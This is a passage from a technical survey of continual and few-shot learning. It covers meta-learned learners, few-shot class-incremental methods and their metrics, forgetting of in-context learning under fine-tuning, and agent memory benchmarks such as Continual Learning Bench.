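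Another experiment removes this complication by keeping the number of characters at ten and raising the number of drawings of each from 10 to 200. Two of the learners did worse, although more examples should help. OML's error rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, because each additional gradient step can overwrite something it has learned, and the transformer's rose from 0.4% to 89.9%. The Bayesian learner's error stayed at 0.2%.

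The rule learned by Irie and colleagues also becomes less accurate as the sequence of tasks gets longer. After practice on sequences of five tasks, its accuracy on pairs of Omniglot characters was 92.3% for 5 tasks, 82.0% for 10 and 67.6% for 20, where guessing gives 50%. In a more varied test, a model that had practised on three tasks went through four: digits 0 to 4, CIFAR-10 photographs, digits 5 to 9 and clothing. Its final accuracy on the first task was 78.9%, not far below the 89.7% it reached on that task alone. Its accuracy on the fourth task was only 30.1%, compared with 59.2% on that task alone. On a sequence longer than it had practised, this model remembered old tasks fairly well but lost much of its ability to learn new ones, which a test of forgetting alone would not detect.

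### Tasks from outside the practice family

Most of the successes above were on new classes from the same dataset as the practice sequences. Beaulieu and colleagues left testing ANML on a different kind of task to future work. The evidence for the other methods is mixed.

Lee and colleagues tested learners trained in advance on Chinese characters on Omniglot, a modest change from one kind of handwriting to another. OML's error rate on ten characters was 44.5%, compared with 4.6% for a version trained in advance on Omniglot. The Bayesian learner did much better, with 2.3% after training on Chinese characters and 0.8% after training on Omniglot. When the task was to say how far a character had been rotated, however, every method failed to transfer. On a scale where perfect answers have a loss of 0 and random guesses average 1, the Bayesian learner's loss was 0.04 on new Chinese characters and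 0.64 on Omniglot. The Bayesian learner stored its observations perfectly, so the error came from the frozen network, which had produced the wrong observations.

Larger changes are harder still. The model of Irie and colleagues that did well on handwritten digits scored 55.8% on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, little better than chance. Meta-training on miniImageNet as well as Omniglot, and using photographs to choose the model, raised this to 68.6%. With their learning rule on top of a frozen vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, they got 68.3% on a reduced version of CIFAR-100 that had five tasks of two classes each. This model did badly on one of the tasks even when it learned that task alone, so forgetting was only part of the problem. Methods that adapt a pretrained model through learned prompts score above 80% on the full version, which has ten times as many classes.

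OSAKA showed the same weakness in learners with fixed lower layers. A wider range of practice tasks should help, though it can't cover every future change. In Irie and colleagues' four-task test, adding a third dataset to meta-training raised average accuracy from 43.9% to 50.9%.

Javed and White suggest periodically updating the representation on a buffer of recent data and freezing it between updates. Their initial experiments were encouraging. But a buffer of only recent data would train the representation itself on a changing stream, so it could forget the earlier kinds of task that meta-training had prepared it for.

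## Adding new classes from a few examples

Most of the learners described so far faced small tasks, each with its own labels, but a deployed classifier often has a single, growing list of labels. A phone's photo album, for example, may come with categories that its maker trained on hundreds of pictures each, and the owner then adds others by labelling a few photos. In few-shot class-incremental learning, a model starts with many base classes, like the maker's categories, and then receives small batches of new ones. It must choose among all of them without being told whether a picture belongs to an old class or a new one.

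### The standard test

*Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Tao et al., 2020) set out the protocol that most later work follows. On miniImageNet, the model first trains on 60 base classes with 500 images each. Eight sessions follow, each adding five new classes with five examples per class. In each session the model may train only on that session's 25 images, and it is then tested on every class so far, 100 by the end. CIFAR-100 is split the same way. A third dataset, of 200 bird species, has 100 base classes and ten sessions of ten new classes.

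Their own method laid a network of 400 linked reference points over the feature space and penalised any movement of these points during later training. Its accuracy on miniImageNet was 61.3% after training on the base classes and 24.4% after the last session. The best older method they adapted ended at 19.6%. Both final scores are below the 36.8% that a model would get if it stopped learning after the base session and never guessed a new class. Such a model would still get 61.3% of the base pictures right, and these make up 60% of the final test.

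### Damaged features and crowded features

Training on the new pictures can reduce accuracy by changing the weights and damaging what the model had learned. Tao and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, a model classified pictures from all 95 earlier classes as one of the five newest. *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers* (2021) reports an extreme case on the bird dataset. The accuracy of a network that kept updating all its weights fell from 71.0% to 2.7% after one session and to 0.53% after ten, about what guessing would give with 200 classes.

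Accuracy can also fall when no weights change, because a new class can take over part of the feature space previously assigned to an old one. Suppose a frozen network turns each picture into two numbers, and the model assigns the picture to the class with the nearest average, as a prototypical network does. Wolves are a base class with an accurate average at $(0,0)$. Huskies are a new class whose true centre is $(4,0)$, but the model has only five examples of them, at $(0,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,-2)$ and $(5,0)$, which average $(2.4,0)$.

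A wolf picture at $(1.5,0)$ is 1.5 from the wolf average and 2.5 from the true husky centre, so a model with a good estimate would classify it correctly. But it is only 0.9 from the estimated husky average, so the model calls it a husky. If pictures of both classes scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, the bad estimate raises the share of wolves mistaken for huskies from 16% to 27%. Nothing about the wolves has changed, so a penalty on weight changes would not have helped.

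In practice, models more often mistake new classes for base classes than the reverse. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Training-Free Prototype Calibration* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured both errors on CIFAR-100 for FACT, an existing method described below. After the first session, FACT put 66.6% of the pictures from new classes into a base class and 2.1% of the pictures from base classes into a new class. After the eighth session, the figures were 49.3% and 11.8%. *SAFA-SNN* (2025) found the same imbalance in spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses as brain cells do.

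A rough calculation shows why noise in the new averages favours the base classes. Suppose there are 200 features, each with a variance of 0.25 within a class, so a picture's squared distance from its true class centre averages 50. An average of five examples has an error of its own, which adds $50/5 = 10$. If the nearest base class is at a squared distance of 16 from the new one, the typical squared distances are:

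| Picture from | To the base average | To the new average | Margin for the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base class | 50 | 76 | 26 |
| New class | 66 | 60 | 6 |

With only two features, the error in the new class's average can easily point towards the old class, but with 200 it mostly points in directions unrelated to either class. In the 200-feature case, this makes the new average a little too far from everything. The base classes also have an advantage because the network learned its features to tell them apart, whereas it never learned to separate the new classes from anything.

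### Freezing the features and storing averages

Most current methods start from a simple recipe:

1. Train the whole network on the base classes.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, which is everything below the output layer.
3. Store the average feature vector of each base class.
4. When a new class arrives, compute and store the average of its five examples.
5. Assign each test picture to the class with the most similar average.

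Freezing the feature extractor is not enough to prevent forgetting. In the bird experiments of *Few-Shot Incremental Learning with Continually Evolved Classifiers*, a frozen extractor with an ordinary trained output layer ended at 3.9% accuracy. Comparing directions in feature space instead of raw outputs raised this to 30.4%, and using class averages as the classifier raised it to 49.3%. The output layer therefore caused much of the collapse, as in Davari and colleagues' experiments on ordinary networks.

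The recipe, which keeps the features frozen, nearly eliminates forgetting, but the model barely learns the new classes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on miniImageNet in *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*. After eight sessions, the model recognised only 10.6% of the pictures from new classes. Its accuracy on base classes fell from 84.0% to about 80.7%, and competition from the new classes must account for all of that loss because the features were frozen.

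### What a single average hides

That model's accuracy over all 100 classes was 52.6%, even though it fails on nine out of ten pictures from the new classes. The base classes dominate the average because there are more of them. A model that gets 80% on base classes and 0% on new ones scores 48% overall, and so does a model that gets 60% and 30%, but only the second has learned anything since its base training.

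The harmonic mean separates them. For base accuracy $b$ and new accuracy $n$ it is

$$H = \frac{2bn}{b+n}$$

The harmonic mean of old-class and new-class accuracy is 0 for the first model and 40% for the second. It stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a model can't make up for failure on new classes by doing well on old ones.

Another common score, the performance drop, is accuracy after the base session minus accuracy after the last session. Papers often present it as a measure of forgetting. The frozen model of Wang, Chen and colleagues had a performance drop of 31 points, although its accuracy on the base classes fell by only about three. Nearly all of the drop came from adding classes that the model never learned.

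Both of these averages are still widely used. *Can Synthetic Images Conquer Forgetting?* (2025) uses overall accuracy in each session, and its average over sessions, as its two main measures. *Few-shot Class-Incremental Learning via Generative Co-Memory Regularization* (2026) reports more than 80% accuracy after the base session on all three standard datasets, and more than 60% in the next seven sessions. On miniImageNet, which has 35 new classes after seven sessions, a model that kept 80% accuracy on the base classes would need only about 26% on the new ones to reach 60% overall.

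Papers also differ in what they average. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the accuracies of all the individual classes. This is much stricter than the harmonic mean of two group averages, so the two scores can't be compared. If 99 classes have 80% accuracy and one has 1%, the per-class version gives 45%.

### Leaving room for future classes

Ordinary training spreads the base classes over the whole feature space, so a new class has to land among them. FACT, introduced by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Forward Compatible Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, packs the base classes more tightly to leave gaps. During base training it does the following:

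1. Add a set of virtual classes to the classifier, each with its own point in feature space but no pictures.
2. Train the model in the usual way to give each picture its correct label.
3. Hide the correct class and train the model, with a small weight, to pick the nearest virtual class as its second choice. This pulls each base class towards a virtual one and away from the other base classes.
4. Blend the half-processed features of two pictures from different classes, treat the result as a picture of an unknown class, and train the model to assign it to a virtual class. The nearest real class should now be the second choice.

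After base training, the model freezes its feature extractor and adds the average feature vector of each new class as it arrives. On the bird dataset, FACT's final overall accuracy was 56.9%, against 49.3% for plain class averages. By default, FACT uses as many virtual classes as there will be new classes, a number that wouldn't be known in advance in deployment.

The gaps don't seem to have helped the new classes much in every case. Zhou and colleagues report better accuracy on new bird species, but when Wang, Chen and colleagues ran FACT on miniImageNet, it recognised only 12.4% of pictures from the new classes, compared with 10.6% for the plain recipe. A gap in feature space helps only if the new class is mapped into it, and a frozen extractor maps new pictures according to its old training, so they may be outside the gap.

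### Correcting the new averages

Wang, Zhou and colleagues noticed that a frozen extractor does capture which classes resemble each other, even for classes it never trained on. With plain class averages on CIFAR-100, 73% of the misclassified new pictures in the first session went to one of the ten most similar base classes out of 60. Their method, TEEN, uses this similarity to correct the new averages, with no further training. If $c_n$ is the average of a new class and $c_b$ that of a base class, the corrected average is

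$$\bar{c}_n = \alpha\, c_n + (1-\alpha)\sum_b w_{b,n}\, c_b, \qquad w_{b,n} = \frac{e^{\tau\cos(c_b,c_n)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\tau\cos(c_{b'},c_n)}}$$

The weights $w_{b,n}$ add up to one and are larger for base classes more similar to the new class. The paper uses $\tau=16$, which gives a base class with a cosine similarity of 0.8 about 25 times the weight of one at 0.6. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 on miniImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, so base classes make up 90% of each new average on CIFAR-100.

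Moving a new class closer to the class it is confused with can reduce the confusion, as the calculation above shows. With $\alpha=0.5$ and all the weight on the nearest base class, the corrected average lies halfway between the two. Its squared distance from the base average falls from 16 to 4, but the noise falls from 10 to 2.5. The margin for new pictures rises from 6 to 9.5, and that for base pictures falls from 26 to 6.5. The correction therefore increases the new classes' margin by reducing the base classes' large one.

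In the first session, 91% of the pictures that TEEN corrected belonged to new classes, and 77% of those it newly misclassified belonged to base classes. After eight sessions on CIFAR-100, TEEN mistook 36.7% of new-class pictures for base classes, compared with 49.3% for FACT, but it mistook 18.8% of base-class pictures for new classes, compared with 11.8% for FACT. The method needs base classes that resemble the new ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all their new classes came from the same dataset as the base classes, and leave other cases to future work.

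ConCM, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, learns the correction. It works as follows:

1. List attributes of the base classes, using related words for each class name from the dictionary WordNet, and store the average features of the pictures that share each attribute.
2. Practise on base classes. A small network receives the average of a few pictures, along with the stored attributes, and learns to predict the average of all the class's pictures.
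3. When a new class arrives, use this network to correct its five-picture average.
4. Generate artificial feature vectors around the stored averages of all classes, old and new.
5. Use them to train a small layer on top of the frozen extractor, so that each class moves towards its own target direction. The targets are equally far apart, and the method recomputes them each session to stay as close as possible to where the classes already are.

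Most of the improvement came from training the small layer. On miniImageNet, the plain recipe averaged 12.8% accuracy on new classes over the eight sessions, and training the layer raised this to 35.2%. Adding the corrected averages raised it to 40.7%, adding the equally spaced targets instead raised it to 46.8%, and adding both raised it to 51.7%. Like the strongest competing methods, ConCM also replays five examples of each new class, which relaxes Tao and colleagues' rule that a model may use only the current session's data.

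### Recent results

The table shows percentage accuracies on miniImageNet after the last session, from experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues. The base-class figures, the first row's harmonic mean and both separate accuracies for Mamba-FSCIL are calculated from their other figures. OrCo (2024) moves the classes towards perpendicular target directions, and Mamba-FSCIL (2024) adds a sequence model on top of the features.

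| Method | Base classes | New classes | All classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor with class averages | 80.7 | 10.6 | 52.6 | 18.7 |
| FACT | 73.4 | 12.4 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| TEEN | 67.0 | 28.9 | 51.8 | 40.4 |
| Mamba-FSCIL | 80.1 | 28.2 | 59.4 | 41.7 |
| OrCo | 65.0 | 42.6 | 56.0 | 51.4 |
| ConCM | 70.9 | 43.5 | 59.9 | 53.9 |

ConCM and Mamba-FSCIL are half a point apart over all classes, but ConCM is 15 points better on new classes and nine points worse on old ones, so the better choice depends on the use. Plain class averages remain the best choice if only the base classes matter. ConCM's results on CIFAR-100 were similar, at about 69% on base classes and 42% on new ones.

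### Prompts and adapters on a pretrained model

The methods above mostly train their features on the base classes alone. A model pretrained on a very large image collection gives much better features for the new classes. The learner keeps that model frozen and trains only a small addition to it.

One such addition is a prompt. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a vector. *Achieving More with Less* (2025) describes prompt tuning as inserting a few extra vectors among these, at the first layer or at every layer, and training only the extra ones. Ten prompts of 768 numbers each would add 7,680 trainable numbers to a model that may have 86 million weights. Some methods keep a pool of prompts and choose from it for each picture. The other common addition is an adapter, a small trainable network. The version in *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based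 Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) sits after the frozen image encoder and transforms its features.

Prompts and adapters are still weights that every class shares, so training them on each new session can cause forgetting. A cautious approach is to train them on the base classes, freeze them, and then store class averages as before.

*Sculpting Margin Penalty* (2025) studied how adapter training on the base classes affects the new ones. A margin penalty requires the correct class to outscore the others by a fixed amount, which separates the base classes more sharply. On CIFAR-100, a large margin gave 93.5% on base classes and 73.8% on new ones, while no margin gave 92.5% and 81.1%. Merging adapters trained in these two ways gave 93.4% and 80.2%, far better overall than the large margin alone. But the harmonic mean of the two accuracies after merging is 86.3%, compared with 86.4% for no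 margin, so merging mostly traded a little new-class accuracy for a little base-class accuracy.

*DSS-Prompt* (2025), which adds prompts to a pretrained vision transformer, reaches 80% accuracy on the new classes of CIFAR-100, nearly twice what ConCM reached. Pretraining is probably the reason, but it also means the two results measure different things. The pretraining images probably include many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-100, so the classes may be new to the classifier but not to the features. Even with pretraining, the gap between old and new classes is 13 points, and the paper lists a better balance between them as future work.

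### A sequence of support sets

The protocol of Tao and colleagues always starts with a large set of base classes that stay in the test. Antoniou, Patacchiola and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Benchmarks for Continual Few-Shot Learning*, built a benchmark that leaves the initial training classes out of the test. A learner trains on one group of classes and then receives a sequence of small support sets made from other classes. It sees each support set once and loses access to it before the next arrives, though it may store a summary. At the end it must classify new pictures of the classes in all the support sets.

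The benchmark has four kinds of sequence:

| Task | What each support set brings |
|---|---|
| A | New pictures of the same classes |
| B | New classes, each with its own label |
| C | New classes that reuse the old labels, so one label comes to cover several unrelated classes |
| D | New classes, with more than one support set for each group of classes |

Antoniou and colleagues used Omniglot and a new dataset, SlimageNet64, which has 200 small pictures of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its training classes are mostly living things and its test classes mostly objects, to make the change from training to testing harder. They also measured memory use by dividing the size of what a learner stores by the size of the pictures it has received. For example, a learner that keeps 1,024 numbers for a three-colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels would score 0.08.

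The table gives accuracies in per cent for support sets of five classes with one image per class. MAML++ is an improved version of MAML, and SCA combines learned embeddings with gradient steps.

| Method | Omniglot, B, 3 sets | Omniglot, B, 10 sets | Omniglot, C, 10 sets | SlimageNet64, B, 10 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 95.3 | 83.7 | 27.4 | 12.3 |
| MAML++, small version | 38.2 | 11.3 | 27.8 | 3.6 |
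| SCA | 96.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 14.6 |
| Guessing | 6.7 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

On task B, the small MAML++ scored only slightly higher than a learner that recognised just the last support set. Prototypical networks did well on this task with far less memory, because they store a separate average for each class. On task C, each average mixes ten unrelated characters and is nearly useless. A learner that can also adjust its weights does much better there.

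Some of the other results were wrong because of errors in the original code, which Kowadlo, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) found and corrected with its developers in *Expanding continual few-shot learning benchmarks to include recognition of specific instances*. On task D, the code mishandled labels when a class appeared in more than one support set. Fixing this raised the accuracy of prototypical networks on ten characters from 49.0% to 97.9%. The original task D results for Omniglot, which were below 50% for every method, are therefore unusable. The fine-tuning baseline had kept only the updates from the last support set, which made it appear to forget everything. Its corrected accuracy on task D was 37.8%, up from 7.9%.

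Kowadlo and colleagues then raised the number of classes to 200. On Omniglot, with classes arriving five at a time, the accuracy of prototypical networks fell from 88.0% with 20 classes to 80.3% with 200. Their weights don't change during the sequence, so the drop comes from competition between classes rather than forgetting, this time without any base classes. Over the same increase, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 6.6% for fine-tuning, and from 73.5% to 18.6% for fine-tuning with a small store of old examples.

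### Recognising one particular object

A robot that puts things in a particular bin needs to recognise that bin among similar ones. Kowadlo and colleagues added a test of this ability to the benchmark. The learner sees 20 pictures from a single class, spread over several support sets, and must later match a test picture to one of the 20. The test pictures are the same ones, but the harder versions add random noise or cover part of the image with circles.

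Without noise, prototypical networks got about 92% right on Omniglot and nearly 100% on SlimageNet64. This is an easy test for a frozen network because the test picture is identical to one whose features it has stored. When the pictures arrived one at a time, fine-tuning got only 6.7% on SlimageNet64, where guessing gives 5%. Replay raised this to 66.9%.

With heavy noise or large circles, the order often reversed, and fine-tuning with replay beat prototypical networks on both datasets. Kowadlo and colleagues attribute the drop for prototypical networks to their inability to adjust their features to the pictures at hand. No method was satisfactory under these conditions. In the SlimageNet64 photographs, learners can identify a picture from its background even when a circle covers the object, so the results on that dataset may overstate how well they recognise objects.

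## Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

A large language model can learn a new task without any change to its weights. If its input contains three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled fourth, the model will usually give the fourth a sensible label. This is called in-context learning, and the input is called the prompt. The labelled reviews are a support set, the fourth review is a query, and the weights, fixed by earlier training on text, act as the meta-parameters. The model adapts by processing the prompt, with no inner-loop gradient step, so the adaptation lasts only while the prompt is in its input.

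A language model that learns from examples in its prompt does not update its weights, so sorting reviews in one prompt and translating in the next does not overwrite earlier learning. The model can still forget if someone trains it further, or if a task requires more earlier experience than fits in the prompt.

### How a prompt holds a task

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analyse a model simple enough to solve on paper. It has one layer of attention, the operation with which language models combine information from different parts of the input, in a simplified linear form. Each task is a rule $y = \theta\cdot x$ plus noise, with its own $\theta$. The prompt lists $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a query $x$. After pretraining on many random tasks with long prompts, the model's answer is

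$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\left(x_i^\top C^{-1} x\right)$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the inputs. Each example's answer counts according to how well its input matches the query.

For a task with $\theta=2$ and single-number inputs with variance 1, the model estimates a slope of $6/4=1.5$ from the examples $(1,2)$, $(-1,-2)$ and $(1,2)$, and more examples bring the estimate closer to 2. A prompt from a task with $\theta=-3$ would give a negative slope. The next prompt could return to the first task with no loss, because the weights never contain $\theta$.

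### What fine-tuning does to other tasks

Long prompts use a lot of compute, so developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on one task until it needs no examples. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects performance on other tasks. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a dataset in which the model answers "True" or "False" to whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on eight other tasks with one or four examples in the prompt. The table gives some of the one-example scores. The measure differs by task, but higher is always better.

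| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (also inference between sentences) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| Web Questions | 9.7 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| English–German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| XSum (summarising news) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced six of the eight scores to almost zero. The average changed little because the large gain on CB, which uses the same kind of answer as RTE, nearly canceled the losses. Four examples in the prompt were no better than one, and the TriviaQA score stayed at 0.11. The image networks of Inamdar and colleagues recovered most of their old accuracy from five examples, but they did so by taking gradient steps that repaired the weights, which a prompt can't do.

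Much of the damage came from the model learning the format of the answers. After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False". To find out when it learned this format, Wang, Si and colleagues compared its gradients on RTE with its gradients on a copy of RTE with shuffled labels, which can teach only the format. The cosine similarity between the two was near 1 at the start of training and about 0.2 after 400 steps, so the model learned the format first and the content later.

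Their remedy, ProMoT, uses this order:

1. Freeze the model and tune a prompt for the new task, as in the prompt tuning of image models. This soft prompt is too small to learn much more than the format.
2. Freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model with the prompt in place.
3. Remove the soft prompt for any task with a different format.

RTE accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The prompt and the model have to be trained in separate stages. When Wang, Si and colleagues trained them together, the TriviaQA score was 0.75, and with a fixed random prompt it was 0.83. The trivia knowledge evidently survived training on RTE when the format was stored in the prompt rather than in the model. This resembles the image classifiers whose features still distinguished the old classes after their output layers had become outdated.

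Two-stage training doesn't prevent all forgetting. Using it to fine-tune on English–French translation raised the English–German score from 4.0 to 15.5, but lowered the XSum score from 6.4 to 1.5 and the TriviaQA score from 17.6 to 13.6. Varied training data also helped, as ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and translation together left the TriviaQA score at 15.8.

### Which weights to change

In the one-layer model, fine-tuning can destroy in-context learning in another way. One matrix matches the query to the entries in the prompt, and the value matrix determines what each matched entry adds to the answer. Fine-tuning on a task $\theta_0$ with no examples in the prompt reaches its lowest error by writing $\theta_0$ into the value matrix and weighting all entries equally. The answer is then right when the query is the only entry, but when the prompt contains examples, the model averages over all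 of it, regardless of which inputs resemble the query, and the average tends to zero.

If only the value matrix can change, the matching stays intact. The table shows results calculated from Lee, Sohn and Lee's formulas for inputs of 16 numbers, without noise. An error of 100 equals the error from always answering zero.

| Fine-tuning on $\theta_0$ | $\theta_0$, no examples | $\theta_0$, many examples | Opposite task $-\theta_0$, many examples |
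|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Value matrix only | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value matrix only, with and without examples in training | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Putting examples into the fine-tuning data helps with the target task but makes the model slightly worse at learning other tasks, because it comes to rely more on its parameters $\theta_0$ and less on the prompt.

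These figures apply to prompts with many examples, not to learning from one or five. With 16 inputs, no noise and long prompts in pretraining, the pretrained model needs about 15 examples to do better than always answering zero. Lee, Sohn and Lee also report experiments on synthetic and real data that agree with the theory's qualitative predictions.

There is less evidence on large models. Wang, Si and colleagues tested no model with more than 15 billion weights. They cite a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues in which larger models forgot less, but that study mostly used tasks with similar formats, where the problem Wang, Si and colleagues found would hardly arise. The main tests of frontier models on task streams in 2026 do not change the models' weights.

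### Several tasks in one prompt

A language model agent, which works through a task in steps and acts on the results, can avoid fine-tuning by keeping its experience as text. One reason to prefer this is that Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that large models often, though not always, generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information.

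But examples in a prompt can interfere with each other. Suppose half the examples in a long prompt for the one-layer model come from the task with $\theta=2$ and half from the task with $\theta=-3$. The estimated slope is then about −0.5, which is wrong for both tasks. This is the same compromise as using a single starting point between two task distributions, although no weight has changed.

Full-scale language models are much better at picking out the relevant examples, but they still make mistakes. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts four kinds of memory experiment from psychology, with 56 questions each. In the interference test, where the stored facts resemble and compete with one another, a model with the full history in its prompt got 82.1% right, and a simple system that searched for relevant passages got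 67.9%. A version given the correct evidence got 89.3%, so bad retrieval explains only part of the errors. Each question is worth 1.8 points, so small differences between systems are unreliable.

The other limit is the length of the stream. A transformer that Lee, Jeon and colleagues meta-trained on sequences of ten characters broke down on sequences of twenty. Frontier models accept far longer inputs, but a long enough stream will exceed any fixed limit, and the agent then has to choose what to keep.

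### Notes outside the weights

The usual solution is an external memory, a store of text from which the agent retrieves a few items for each new task. An early example, *CLIN* (2023), got better at simulated science experiments over repeated attempts without changing its model. It beat Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its own attempts, by 23 points on repeated tasks. Its memory also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

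An agent may stop finding old notes even though they remain in its memory store. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this with a frozen model, Qwen-Plus. The agent attempted 200 tasks of type A, then 200 of type B, and stored what it learned from each. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, type A tasks required putting an object somewhere, and type B tasks required cleaning it first. In BabyAI, a grid world, type A tasks mixed several kinds of instruction, while type B tasks always required finding an object.

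They compared four designs. One stored a full record of each attempt. The other three stored short lessons that the model drew from each attempt, either in a bundle or one by one, and the last of these searched again every four steps. Each search returned one record or about three lessons, so the agent always learned from few examples. The table gives success rates (%) on new tasks of type B.

| Memory | ALFWorld, B only | ALFWorld, A then B | BabyAI, B only | BabyAI, A then B |
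|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | – | 49 | – |
| Full records | 80.5 | 71.0 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Bundled lessons | 65.5 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |
| Separate lessons | 55.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| Separate lessons, repeated search | 79.5 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 45.5 |

In ALFWorld, full records worked best within one type of task but transferred badly to other types. An agent that retrieves a record from type A gets a procedure without the cleaning step. The harm occurred on tasks that the agent couldn't do without memory, where success dropped by 26 points. Lessons such as "check countertops and tables first" are less specific and did less harm.

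Hu and colleagues highlight the use of separate lessons in BabyAI, where it gained 15 points from earlier experience, the most of any design. But that gain took the agent from 32% to 47%, below the 49% it reached with no memory. A measure of transfer that compares a system only with itself can score it highly for starting poorly, as SAUCE did for image networks.

The same design also caused the most forgetting. After the agent moved on to B, its success on A fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, below the 70% it achieved with no memory. The store had filled with nearly identical lessons about searching a grid, and the agent retrieved those when it searched for help with A. Bundled lessons caused no such drop. With two runs of 100 test tasks per design, chance alone could produce differences of about five points, so most of the smaller losses that Hu and colleagues report are inconclusive.

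This kind of forgetting is easier to undo than forgetting caused by changes to a model's weights, because the old lessons are still stored. If retrieval does more harm than good, the operator can switch it off and get the original model back.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frontier models improve with experience. It has 301 tasks in six sequences. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables change names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. In another sequence, the agent maps radio transmitters from 90 scans and has to remember those that have gone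 silent.

A strong model can score well on such tasks without learning anything, so the benchmark compares each system with a copy that starts every task afresh. If $\bar{r}^{\text{sf}}$ is the average reward with experience, $\bar{r}^{\text{sl}}$ the reward without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible reward, the normalised gain is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}$$

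If the maximum is 1 and experience raises the reward from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or 33% of the possible improvement.

The table shows the current leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, with rewards and gains as percentages. The reward is scaled like the gain, but always against GPT-5.4 without experience. "Full history" keeps as many earlier tasks in the prompt as will fit. The notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites as it goes, Mem0 extracts and retrieves individual memories, and ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress their history when it gets long.

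| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 | $14 |
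| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | 15.5 | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 12.0 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 8.1 | $13 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6 | 3.6 | $15 |

No system captured more than a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true for reward but less clear for gains. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more than the full history but ended with a lower reward, so it must have done worse without experience. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 was 7.8% in the paper but is 15.6% on the leaderboard, so the order in the middle of the table is not very reliable.

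The results are also out of date, as the leaderboard has no system built on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, although Snorkel AI lists these models on its other benchmarks. The sequences are short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours keeping everything.

Agents often kept wrong conclusions from early tasks despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Others relied too heavily on the latest tasks. To separate these problems, Asawa and colleagues count gain on the first task after the environment changes as stability and gain on the tasks after that as plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated practice under unchanged conditions. Stability here measures how well knowledge carries into new conditions, whereas a test of forgetting in the usual sense would bring back the old database and measure how well the agent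 still handled it.

### AgentCL

Even a perfect memory of earlier tasks can't help with later ones if the tasks have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore controls how the tasks in a stream relate. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, which its naive streams don't guarantee. The tasks cover coding, web research, and language understanding and reasoning.

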